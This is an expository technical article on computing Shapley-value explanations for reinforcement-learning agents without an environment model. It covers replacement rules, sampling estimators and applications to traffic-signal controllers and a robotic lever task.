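# Shapley-value explanations of reinforcement learning agents without an environment model

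## What a Shapley explanation of an agent requires

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Such agents play some games better than any human and control complex physical systems. Most choose actions with a neural network, whose output comes without an explanation. One way to explain a choice is to divide the credit for it among the things the agent observed when making it. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, is a rule for doing this. Applied to an agent, it measures how much each observed quantity, such as a coordinate or a square on a board, raised or lowered the probability of an action or the reward that followed.

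The Shapley rule is short, and most of the difficulty lies in getting its inputs. The calculation compares an agent that knows certain things about its situation with an agent that knows fewer. This requires knowing which situations the agent meets and, for some questions, what would happen if it acted differently. Both depend on how the environment works, which is often unknown or takes a lot of work to describe.

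### The agent and its environment

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the setting with a car that navigates by road signs. A sign at each junction shows the direction and distance to the destination. The first sign points right and reads 10 miles. The car turns right and reaches a second sign, which points left and reads 2 miles. The car turns left and arrives.

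The *state* is what the car observes at a junction, here (R, 10) and then (L, 2). Each entry in the state is a *state feature*, and the two features here are direction and distance. The *action* is the turn the car makes. Every turn earns a reward of −1, and reaching the destination adds 10. At the first junction, a left turn would also have led to the destination by an equally long route. At the second junction, a right turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip.

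A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The *value function* $v^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy. With $\gamma = 1$ the car's value is 9 at the second junction (−1 for the turn, +10 for arriving) and 8 at the first.

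The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of the next state $s'$ given the present state $s$ and action $a$. States, actions, transition dynamics, rewards and discount factor make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard formal description of such a problem. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

An *environment model* is an explicit description of the transition dynamics and the rewards. An agent can do without one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* draws the line simply: a model-based method learns a model and derives a controller from it, and a model-free method learns the controller directly. The best-known model-free method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step moves it part of the way towards what the step revealed:

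$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\,\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward just earned, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $b$ runs over the actions available there. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the step size $\alpha$ is one half. The first time the car turns left at (L, 2), it earns 9, and the estimate for that turn rises to 4.5. The next time it turns right at (R, 10), it earns −1 and reaches a junction whose best estimate is 4.5, so the estimate for the right turn moves halfway towards 3.5. After enough trips, the estimates settle at 8 and 9 and the car drives well. But the table doesn't record where a turn leads, so someone who wants to explain the car with only the table and the policy cannot recover the map.

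Many model-free agents train in a simulator, whose code contains the dynamics in some form. A simulator that one can only run still does not count as an environment model here, because it produces outcomes one at a time and gives no probabilities to put into a formula.

### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set $F$ of $n$ players and a *characteristic function* $v$, which assigns a value $v(C)$ to every *coalition* $C$, that is, to every subset of the players. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

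$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

The bracket is the player's marginal contribution, the amount by which the coalition's value changes when $i$ joins. The fraction in front looks arbitrary until one imagines the players entering a room one at a time, in random order. It is the probability that exactly the members of $C$ are already inside when $i$ walks in. So the same number can be written as an average over orderings,

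$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_O\big[v(B_i(O) \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i(O))\big],$$

where $B_i(O)$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in the ordering $O$. This version also suggests a way of estimating the value, by sampling orderings.

Beechey and colleagues' example is a parliament of 100 members in which parties A and B hold 49 seats each and party C holds 2. A coalition is worth 1 if it has a majority and 0 if it does not. No party has a majority alone, but any two do together, with 98 seats for A and B and 51 for either of them with C. In every order of arrival, the second party to join turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party is second in two of the six orderings, so each gets 1/3, even though C has only 2 seats. The subset formula gives the same result for C, which adds 1 when it joins A alone and 1 when it joins B alone, each with weight 1/6, and adds nothing to the empty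 coalition or to A and B together.

Shapley justified the rule by proving that it alone satisfies a short list of axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the value with everyone present and the value with no one.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of the shares in those two.
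- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same share.
- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Splitting the total equally among all players satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it would give a quarter of the power to a fourth party with no seats. Nullity is arguably the most important axiom for explanation, because it entitles a reader to treat a zero as a sign of irrelevance. Much of the dispute below is about what that zero refers to.

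### When a feature is unknown

A Shapley explanation of an agent treats the state features as the players. The value of a coalition might be the probability of turning right when the car knows only the features in that coalition. The policy doesn't give this probability, because it maps complete states to actions and doesn't define what the car does when it can see the distance but not the arrow. Defining the game therefore requires a rule for handling missing features. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) stress that this choice matters a great deal. Shapley's theorem picks out one division of credit for a given characteristic function, but there are many ways to build that function, and they give very different divisions.

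Two rules dominate the literature. Write $f$ for the function to be explained, $x$ for the input at hand, $X$ for a random input, and $\bar{C}$ for the features outside the coalition. *Marginal replacement* fills in the unknown features with values drawn regardless of the known ones:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_C, X_{\bar{C}})\big].$$

*Conditional replacement* averages over complete inputs that agree with the known features, weighted by how often they occur:

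$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_C = x_C\big].$$

Marginal replacement is also called "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional replacement "observational" or "on-manifold". For an agent, an input's frequency is how often the agent visits that state.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the smallest case in which the rules part company. Let $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$, a function that ignores its second input. Let both inputs be 0 or 1, always equal to each other, with both values equally likely. At the input (1, 1) the coalitions have these values:

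| Known features | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Marginal replacement then draws $x_1$ independently of $x_2$, so the value is 0.5. Under conditional replacement, $x_2 = 1$ leaves only the input (1, 1), so the value is 1. With two players there are two orderings, so each Shapley value is the average of two marginal contributions. Marginal replacement gives $x_1$ a share of ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 and $x_2$ a share of 0. Conditional replacement gives each feature a share of ½(0.5 + 0) = 0.25.

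The car example has the same form as this function. Let $x_1 = 1$ when the arrow points right and $x_2 = 1$ when the distance is 10 miles, and let $f$ be the probability of turning right under a policy that depends only on the arrow. On the car's route, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. Should the distance get half of the credit for the turn, or none?

### The case for each answer

Janzing and colleagues hold that the answer is none, because a feature the function never reads should get no credit. Conditional replacement breaks that principle. It satisfies the nullity axiom only for the game it constructs, in which $x_2$ does make a difference, and this doesn't help someone asking about $f$. Their argument for marginal replacement is causal. They separate the true features of an object from the numbers fed into the algorithm, and ask what happens to the output if one sets some of those numbers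 by hand. Setting an input by hand removes its dependence on the others, so the remaining inputs keep their ordinary joint distribution. In the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causation, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_C = x_C)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_C, X_{\bar{C}})]$, where $Y$ is the output, which is exactly marginal replacement. The argument was directed at the theory behind SHAP, the most widely used software package for Shapley explanations, which called for conditional replacement and treated the marginal kind as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues think this theory was wrong and marginal replacement is the correct method.

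Sundararajan and Najmi point out another problem, which arises when conditional replacement is computed from data. If each feature value of an input occurs nowhere else in the dataset, as is common with continuous measurements, any one feature is enough to identify the input. The first feature in each ordering then gets all the credit, so every feature receives an equal share regardless of the function. They also fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but conditional replacement computed from the data gave credit to all seven. Smoothing the data helps, but the attributions then depend on the amount of smoothing. The same problem arises for agents whose states are positions and velocities.

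Against marginal replacement, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that it combines pieces of different inputs, which can produce inputs that never occur when features depend on each other. The car would have to respond to a sign pointing right at 2 miles, for example. A policy that reads only the arrow and one that reads only the distance drive identically on the real route and differ only at impossible signs like this one. Marginal replacement gives all the credit to the arrow for the first policy and to the distance for the second, while conditional replacement gives both policies the same explanation.

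The choice between marginal and conditional replacement matters when someone wants to hide a dependence. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but the overall contribution of sex fell to zero under marginal replacement. Conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both networks.

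Frye and colleagues also built a test with a known answer. They generated points with 20 features and made 1% of them outliers, whose first five features broke a pattern that all the other points followed. They counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features received the five largest shares. Marginal replacement gave wrong explanations a quarter of the time with very little noise and two thirds of the time at the highest noise level, because splicing created new outliers. Conditional replacement did far better. The test somewhat favored it, though, because the experimenters had defined the data distribution and could sample from it exactly, which nobody can do with a real dataset or an unfamiliar agent.

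Neither camp has refuted the other, and probably neither could, because they are answering different questions. Marginal replacement fits questions about intervening on an input, such as whether a faulty distance display would change the car's turn, while conditional replacement fits questions about which information about the situation goes with the turn. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), takes much the same view. The two rules agree only when the features are independent, and an attribution has meaning only relative to the rule used to compute it, so the rule should be reported too. Marginal replacement is more common in practice, partly because it is more convenient. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use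 marginal replacement by default, while conditional replacement requires an estimate of the conditional distribution for every coalition evaluated.

Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional replacement for agents, though they leave the choice to the user. They argue that a policy's response to a state that cannot exist has no clear interpretation. They also argue that neural networks rarely ignore an input altogether, so the guarantee of a zero for unused features is less useful than it seems. Conditional replacement does, however, require more knowledge of the environment.

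### Where the transition dynamics enter

In ordinary machine learning the inputs come from a dataset, whereas an agent produces its own inputs by acting in an environment that affects all of them. The environment's dynamics enter a Shapley explanation at three points.

One is the *steady-state distribution* $p^\pi(s)$, the long-run share of time that the agent spends in each state under its policy. It fixes the baseline $v(\emptyset)$, the agent's average behaviour when it knows nothing, and in the marginal rule it is also the natural source of replacement values. With an environment model one can compute it by solving the equations

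$$p^\pi(s') = \sum_s p^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(s,a)\, p(s' \mid s,a),$$

treating the end of a trip as a jump to the start of the next. The car spends half of its time at each junction, so the baseline probability of a right turn is 0.5. Now suppose the first junction is slippery, and half of the attempted right turns leave the car where it was. The policy has not changed. But the car now makes two attempts there, on average, for each visit to the second junction, the steady-state distribution becomes 2/3 and 1/3, and the baseline rises to 2/3. The features at the first junction now have 1/3 to share between them where they had 1/2. Even an explanation of a single action by a fixed policy therefore depends on the dynamics.

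Conditional replacement needs the steady-state distribution restricted to the states that agree with the known features, $p^\pi(s \mid s_C)$. If the full distribution is available, discarding the states that disagree and rescaling the rest gives this conditional distribution. Working from samples requires a separate estimate for each coalition and each combination of known values, and fewer samples remain as more features are known. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, concede that learning these distributions for all coalitions is "not trivial". They expect rough estimates to be enough, since a good policy usually visits only a small part of a large state space.

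The dynamics matter most in explaining the return the agent actually obtains. An estimate of the return is a function of the state, like an action probability, so the replacement rules apply to it directly. But the actual return can change when the agent knows fewer features, because it may act differently. Beechey and colleagues define the value of a coalition in this case as the expected return from state $s$ when the agent acts on the known features alone whenever it is in $s$, and follows its usual policy everywhere else. Suppose the car is at the second junction with neither feature known. Its average behaviour is to turn left or right with equal probability. A left turn yields 9 and a right turn takes it off the map for −1, so the expected return is 4. At the first junction, not knowing the features does not lower the expected return, since both turns lead to a return of 8.

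The trained car never turns right at the second junction, so no record of its trips, however long, contains the −1. Finding that value requires the map, a log from another driver who made that wrong turn, or a chance to try it.

Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), a framework by Beechey and colleagues, defines a separate game for each of these three quantities, which gives three kinds of explanation. *Behaviour explanations* divide up an action's probability, *prediction explanations* divide up an estimate of the return, and *outcome explanations* divide up the return the agent actually obtains. All three need the visiting frequencies, and outcome explanations also need the altered return.

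### The number of coalitions

A separate obstacle, often confused with this one, is the number of coalitions. A set of $n$ features has $2^n$ coalitions, and the exact Shapley formula uses all of them. That means four for the car, 65,536 for a board of 16 squares, and about 69 billion for 36 features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) gives the total computation for one explanation as on the order of $2^n \times |S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, because each coalition's value is an average over states.

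Even with a perfect environment model, computing Shapley values exactly for an agent with $n$ features requires $2^n$ values of the characteristic function. If the dynamics are unknown, these values can't be calculated, even for an agent with two features, which needs only four. Methods that shorten the sum, such as sampling orderings, require a characteristic function that can already be evaluated. A claim that a technique makes Shapley explanations practical for agents may concern either problem, so it is worth checking which.

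### Access in place of a model

Without an environment model, what one can explain depends on one's access to the agent and its environment. Marginal replacement requires the least access, only a policy that can be queried and a set of states. For each coalition of features, one replaces the other features of the state being explained with values from the set, queries the policy on the resulting states and averages its outputs. If the set consists of states the agent visited, their frequencies serve as an estimate of the steady-state distribution. If the states come from another source, the baseline reflects a different distribution, which changes the Shapley values.

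Stored transitions contain more information, since they record the state, action, reward and next state for each step of past experience. They show some of the consequences of actions, including actions the current policy would not take. *On-policy data* come from the policy being explained. *Off-policy data* come from other policies, often earlier versions of the same agent, which visit states at different frequencies, and this difference needs correcting. Beechey and Şimşek caution that learning altered returns from stored data works only if the data cover the states that matter for the altered behaviour, which in the car example means the data must include driving off the map.

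Live episodes remove that restriction, since one can run the altered behaviour and observe the result. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) defines this standard form of access, in which one may submit any policy and receive a trajectory that begins in a randomly drawn initial state. To measure the return from a particular state, an explainer must first wait for the agent to reach it. If the agent does so in one episode out of ten thousand, each measurement takes about ten thousand episodes. Deliberately worsening the agent's behaviour may also be dangerous outside a simulator.

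A simulator that can return to a chosen state avoids the wait. Krishnamurthy and colleagues distinguish a local simulator, which can be reset to any state already encountered, from a generative model, which accepts any state and action and returns a sampled reward and next state. A generative model is still a source of samples, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "simulator" as another name for it. It is stronger than a local simulator, and with enough queries one could build an environment model by counting outcomes. But it is used mostly in theory. As *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) points out, in a large problem one may not know which states exist, whereas a local reset usually requires only saving the simulator's state and loading it again.

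The local reset is usually enough for explanation, because the agent has normally been in the state being explained. This holds even under marginal replacement, which can create an impossible observation, such as a sign that points right at 2 miles. The simulator doesn't have to place the car before that sign, because the sign is only an input to the policy and the car makes the chosen turn from the real junction.

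## Traffic-signal control: applying SHAP directly to a trained agent

A traffic light on a fixed timetable gives every road a green light, even when no cars are waiting there. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can respond to the traffic instead. Its state comes from detectors at the junction, and its actions are usually *phases*, sets of movements that can have a green light at the same time. Since 2019, several research groups have tried to explain such agents by running SHAP on the trained network, as one would for a network that predicts house prices. This requires only the network and a set of states.

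### Two traffic controllers

Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, trained an agent on real traffic data to control a roundabout with 11 phases. According to *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022), four roads met there, one with an underpass, and queues on a slip road could slow cars that did not need to stop. Cumulative waiting time was 728 seconds with the agent, compared with 3,262 seconds with short fixed phases and 2,594 seconds with long ones.

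The features are the states of the road detectors, and SHAP estimates how each detector affects the agent's preference for a phase, so these are behaviour explanations in the terms used above. The 2022 review reports that detectors facing heavy traffic received high importance and those facing light traffic received little. *The Real Deal*, another 2022 review, covers the obstacles to using such controllers on real roads and describes what appears to be the same study. It adds that detectors placed well ahead of the junction had higher Shapley values because they are better indicators of congestion.

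Rizzo and colleagues conclude that one can extract meaningful explanations from a complex policy. But the difference in importance between busy and quiet roads could come partly from how Shapley values are calculated. If the network's output is a weighted sum of detector readings, each 0 or 1, then under marginal replacement a detector's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its present reading and its average reading. Suppose two detectors have the same weight $w$, and cars occupy one of them 50% of the time and the other 2% of the time. The average size of the Shapley value is $0.5w$ for the busy detector and about $0.04w$ for the quiet one. When a car does reach the quiet detector, that detector's Shapley value is $0.98w$, nearly twice the largest value for the busy one. So a low average importance doesn't show that the agent would ignore a car on that road, because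 the road may just be empty most of the time.

Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021), in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates $Q(s,a)$. Compared with fixed-time signals, their controller improved travel time by 21.49%, waiting time by 27.97% and speed by 20.87%. They used SHAP to show how each feature affected each action. According to the 2022 review, the Shapley values showed how queue length affected the agent's decisions about how long to delay the lights, so the researchers could see that these decisions were reasonable. Since a deep Q-network outputs an estimated return for each action, applying SHAP to its outputs gives prediction explanations.

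In a later dissertation, Schreiber (2022) criticized earlier SHAP work on traffic lights for needing several figures to show how the state affected the action, and for leaving the role of some sensors unclear. Schreiber trained one controller with a neural network and another with XGBoost, which builds its estimates from decision trees. The dissertation also described the junction in two ways, with different actions and state features. The controllers beat three standard ones on travel time, speed and throughput. The explanations depend on the chosen features and actions, because a Shapley value can credit only features included in the state, for actions available to the controller.

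### Estimating a Shapley value by sampling

SHAP contains several algorithms. Rizzo and colleagues estimated their Shapley values by fitting a linear model, a method based on the least-squares form of the Shapley value. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists Schreiber's traffic study among the uses of DeepSHAP, which passes contributions backwards through the layers of a network. DeepSHAP is fast, but it introduces an error that extra samples do not remove. According to Beechey and colleagues, all of SHAP's algorithms approximate marginal replacement. The simplest samples orderings of the features, an approach they trace to Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010).

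Let $x$ be the state to explain and let $f$ be one output of the network, such as the probability of a phase. To estimate the share of feature $i$:

1. Draw an ordering of the features at random.
2. Draw a background state $b$ from a stored set.
3. Build two spliced states. In both, the features that come before $i$ in the ordering take their values from $x$, and the features that come after it take theirs from $b$. Feature $i$ takes its value from $x$ in one spliced state and from $b$ in the other.
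4. Run the network on both states and subtract the second output from the first.
5. Repeat this $m$ times and average the differences.

If $C_k$ is the set of features before $i$ in the $k$-th ordering, $D_k$ is the set of features after it, and $b^k$ is the $k$-th background state, the estimate is

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big[f\big(x_{C_k \cup \{i\}},\, b^k_{D_k}\big) - f\big(x_{C_k},\, b^k_{D_k \cup \{i\}}\big)\Big].$$

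The estimate is unbiased. For a fixed ordering, averaging the first term over all background states gives $v(C_k \cup \{i\})$ under marginal replacement, and averaging the second gives $v(C_k)$. Their difference is the marginal contribution of $i$ in that ordering, and the average of these contributions over all orderings is the Shapley value. Using the same background state in both spliced states causes no bias, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages, and it usually reduces noise. But the estimate is unbiased only for the game that the stored set defines. If the set contains 100 states, more sampling brings the estimate closer to the Shapley value for those 100 states, which may differ from the value for the agent's full experience.

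If the differences have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $m$ independent draws has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. For an action probability, every difference lies between −1 and 1, so $\sigma$ is at most 1, and 10,000 draws give a standard error of at most 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of bounded quantities, implies that about 3,000 draws are enough for a feature's estimate to be within 0.05 of the true value with 95% probability. Neither number of draws depends on the number of features.

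The same draws can also give estimates for every feature at once. The calculation starts from the background state, switches the features to their values in $x$ one at a time in the drawn order, and records how much each switch changes the output. A state with 21 features takes 22 queries per ordering, so 3,000 orderings take 66,000 queries. An exact calculation with 100 background states would take about 210 million. The changes along an ordering add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, so the estimated shares always add up to the difference between the output for $x$ and the average output for the drawn background states.

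Estimators developed since 2024 are designed to reach the same accuracy with fewer queries. Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo first fits a simple function to some of the coalition values. The function, such as a weighted sum or a set of decision trees, must have Shapley values that are easy to calculate exactly. Because Shapley values are linear, those of the original game equal those of the simple function plus those of the remainder, and only the remainder requires sampling. If the remainder varies a tenth as much as the original game, a hundredth as many samples give the same standard error. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the fit and the remainder use separate samples.

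Leverage-score sampling improves the fitted-linear-model method by choosing coalitions according to how strongly each one could affect the fit. For the Shapley value, this makes every coalition size equally likely, whereas the original method favors very small and very large coalitions. Both improvements reduce sampling error, but neither changes the characteristic function, so any fault in the replacement rule remains.

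### What takes the place of the transition dynamics

Every number in these calculations comes from running the trained network on a list of feature values, so the calculations use no state transitions. The environment's dynamics affect the results only through the background set, and only if its states were collected while the agent was running.

The background set determines what the explanation compares the present state with. Suppose the agent gives a green light for the northern road a probability of 0.6. If the background states come from quiet nights, when this probability averages 0.3, the features' Shapley values sum to +0.3. If they come from rush hours, when it averages 0.8, the values sum to −0.2. Both explanations are correct, since the first explains why a green light is more likely than at night and the second why it is less likely than at rush hour.

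A large background set also makes the calculation slower. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* mentions clustering similar states and keeping one representative of each cluster as a remedy. But a representative built by averaging may not be a real state. For example, averaging a state with a green light in the north and one with a green light in the east gives half a green light in each direction.

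The unknown features cause a more serious problem, because marginal replacement draws them without regard to the known ones and can therefore produce impossible states. Beechey and colleagues point out that studies applying SHAP to agents implicitly assume that the state features are independent. Traffic features clearly depend on each other, since queues grow at red lights and a blocked road affects its neighbours. One can still use marginal replacement to describe the network alone, but only if the network's outputs for impossible states are meaningful.

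### An impossible traffic state

*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) uses a simulated four-way junction whose state shows what can go wrong when SHAP is applied directly to an agent. The agent observes 21 numbers. Four give the current phase, one shows whether the phase has lasted for its minimum time, and the other 16 give a density and a queue for each of eight incoming lanes. Density is the share of a lane's capacity that all vehicles take up, and queue is the share that stopped vehicles take up, so the queue can never exceed the density.

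Suppose the state to explain has a nearly empty lane, with a density of 0.1 and no queue, and the background state has a full one, with a density of 0.9 and a queue of 0.8. To keep the example small, let these be the only two features, and let a made-up network output the following probabilities of a green light for the lane:

| Density | Queue | Origin | Probability of green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | background state | 0.9 |
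| 0.1 | 0 | state to explain | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | spliced: heavy traffic, all moving | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | spliced: impossible | $a$ |

The last row describes an impossible state, because stopped vehicles take up eight tenths of the lane while all vehicles together take up only a tenth. The calculation still needs the network's output $a$ for this state. If density comes first in the ordering, it contributes $a - 0.9$ and the queue contributes $0.2 - a$. If the queue comes first, it contributes −0.3 and density contributes −0.4. Averaging the two orderings gives density a share of $(a - 1.3)/2$ and the queue a share of $(-0.1 - a)/2$. The shares add up to −0.7 whatever the value of $a$.

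The split of the −0.7 between density and queue depends on $a$. If $a$ is 0.9, density gets −0.2 and the queue gets −0.5, so the missing queue seems to be the main reason for withholding the green light. If $a$ is 0.1, density gets −0.6 and the queue gets −0.1, so density seems to be the main reason. Two networks that differ only in the output $a$ would control the junction identically. Training does not determine the right value of $a$, since no real lane can produce the corresponding state. More sampling doesn't help either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of a quantity that depends on $a$.

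The phase indicators can produce a different kind of impossible state. If the current phase has the code (1, 0, 0, 0) and the background phase has the code (0, 0, 1, 0), treating the four numbers as separate features can give (1, 0, 1, 0), with two phases active at once. Treating the whole code as one player in the game prevents this. One could also combine the density and queue of each lane, but then one could no longer tell their contributions apart.

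Some spliced states are physically possible but unlike any state encountered in training. For example, combining a long queue on the northern road from one state with long queues on the other roads from another can produce worse congestion than the junction has ever had. The training method can make this problem worse. In *Time critic policy gradient methods for traffic signal control* (2019), Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla trained agents on a simulated roundabout, also with 11 phases, and ended an episode when it reached an unwanted state, such as a queue long enough to interfere with another junction. An agent trained this way gets no practice in dealing with such a queue once it has formed, but splicing may still require its network's output for that situation.

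### Phase numbers, probabilities and estimated returns

Software usually identifies actions by number. These numbers are only labels, so Shapley values that explain the number of the chosen action depend on how the actions are numbered. Suppose a controller with 11 phases chooses phase 2 for half of the spliced states in a coalition and phase 10 for the other half. The average is 6, a phase it never chose. If someone swapped the labels 10 and 3, the average would fall to 2.5 and the Shapley values would change, although the controller would behave exactly as before. Beechey and colleagues therefore reject characteristic functions that sum discrete actions.

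Probabilities do not have this problem. In the same example, the average probability of phase 2 is 0.5, and the average probability of phase 6 is 0. An average of probabilities is itself a probability, so 0.5 is the chance that the controller chooses phase 2 when the unknown features come from a random background state. It does not depend on how the phases are numbered. Averaging the actions themselves can also make sense when they are physical quantities. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, 2021) applied SHAP to an agent that controls a car's speed, where the average of two accelerations is another acceleration.

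Explaining a phase's probability does not always explain the agent's action, because Gozlan and Goldman's agent always takes the most probable phase after training. A detector that raises a phase's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 may change the action even though its share of the probability is tiny, while one that raises it from 0.6 to 0.95 may change nothing. To explain the chosen phase, one can set $f$ to 1 when the agent would choose that phase and 0 otherwise. The value of a coalition is then the fraction of spliced states in which the agent chooses that phase.

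Estimated returns are also safe to average, but easy to misread as reasons for an action. If the reward is the negative of the total waiting time, a long queue lowers the estimated return of every action, because drivers will wait whatever the agent does. If the queue contributes −30 to the estimate for keeping the present phase and −28 to the estimate for switching, it dominates both explanations, although it changes the comparison between the actions by only 2. By linearity, subtracting one set of Shapley values from the other explains the difference between the estimates, which determines the agent's choice. Neither set explains how well the agent performs, because the estimates are for an agent that keeps seeing every feature.

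Estimated returns can be on a scale that is hard to interpret. According to the 2022 review, Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they used SHAP on an agent that handles power-grid emergencies, and converting the raw values into probabilities made them clearer.

### Evidence from other agents

Researchers have also applied SHAP to agents that fly drones, operate cranes and manage production. SHAP can be too slow when an operator needs an explanation immediately. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* reports this problem in a ship-docking experiment by Løver and colleagues, where a simplified copy of the agent, made of decision trees with linear formulas, did better. For analysis afterwards, the experimenters still preferred SHAP to LIME, another method of explaining single decisions.

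The usual evidence for these explanations is that they match what an expert would expect, and the 2022 review takes this agreement as confirmation that the agents behave reasonably. This evidence is weak because a method can rank the busiest roads first even when the network does not give them more weight, as the example of two detectors with equal weights showed. A more direct test of fidelity is to change the features ranked highest and see whether the agent's action changes more often than when other features are changed. But if the new values come from unrelated states, the test also relies on impossible combinations of features. It may then favor marginal replacement only because both give the network the same kind of unrealistic input. Comparing recorded states that differ in only a few features avoids this problem, though such pairs can be scarce.

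Beechey and colleagues make the more basic criticism that earlier studies often leave unclear whether they are explaining behaviour, predictions or outcomes, and that none explains outcomes. A test by Gozlan and Goldman shows why this matters to someone supervising a traffic light. They kept a stationary vehicle in the northbound lane of their simulated junction for ten minutes, beyond the range of the sensors. A queue formed behind it, but the agent's observation of the lane still showed light traffic. SHAP identified the features behind the agent's choice of phase but gave no sign of the growing congestion.

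The network received no information about the stalled vehicle, so SHAP correctly attributed none of the network's output to it. Gozlan and Goldman's own method, SPOT, instead looks ahead by sampling 100 actions from the policy, simulating the result of each distinct one, and repeating this to a depth of three decisions, or 15 simulated seconds. Shortly after the vehicle stopped, the agent strongly favored keeping the current phase, while SPOT recommended switching to another that reduced the expected waiting time. About 50 decisions later, with the vehicle still in place, SPOT's recommendation matched the agent's choice. Gozlan and Goldman have not yet tested whether these recommendations help human operators.

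Another alternative is to build the explanation into the agent. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) designed a network that represents each lane separately and calculates attention weights, which determine how strongly lanes and phases influence one another inside the network. They report that the weights agree with established principles of traffic engineering. Reading the weights requires no background set or spliced states. But the approach works only for agents designed this way from the start, and attention weights are not guaranteed to satisfy Shapley's axioms.

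SHAP can explain an agent that someone else has already trained, and it needs no simulator. SPOT does need one, and in Gozlan and Goldman's test the simulator included the stalled vehicle. At a real junction, a simulator would include a stalled vehicle only if someone had already noticed it and added it.

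## Robotic lever manipulation: using a causal diagram of the state features

Marginal replacement changes some features without changing the others that depend on them, so it can put a long queue in a nearly empty lane. The same problem arises with a robot arm, where turning a joint also moves the gripper and anything the gripper is pushing. An engineer usually knows which part moves which, and can draw this as a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) uses such a diagram to explain an agent that moves a lever, and compares the result with ordinary SHAP.

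### The robot and the task

The robot is an OpenMANIPULATOR-X, a small arm with four joints and a gripper. In each episode the lever starts at a random angle between −1 and 1 radian, and the agent must move it to a random target angle at least 0.4 radians away. The reward is 0 when the lever is within 0.025 radians (about 1.4 degrees) of the target and −1 otherwise.

The state has eight features: the angles of the shoulder, elbow and wrist joints, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. The agent doesn't use the joint at the base. It has four actions. Three turn the shoulder, elbow and wrist, and the fourth is a number that closes the gripper if it is negative and opens it otherwise.

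The learning algorithm, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, trains two networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the return from an action. The actor is the policy, and training shifts its output towards actions with higher estimates. Early attempts rarely reach the target, so the agent learns little from them. Remman and colleagues therefore added hindsight experience replay, which stores extra copies of an attempt with the target replaced by an angle the lever did reach.

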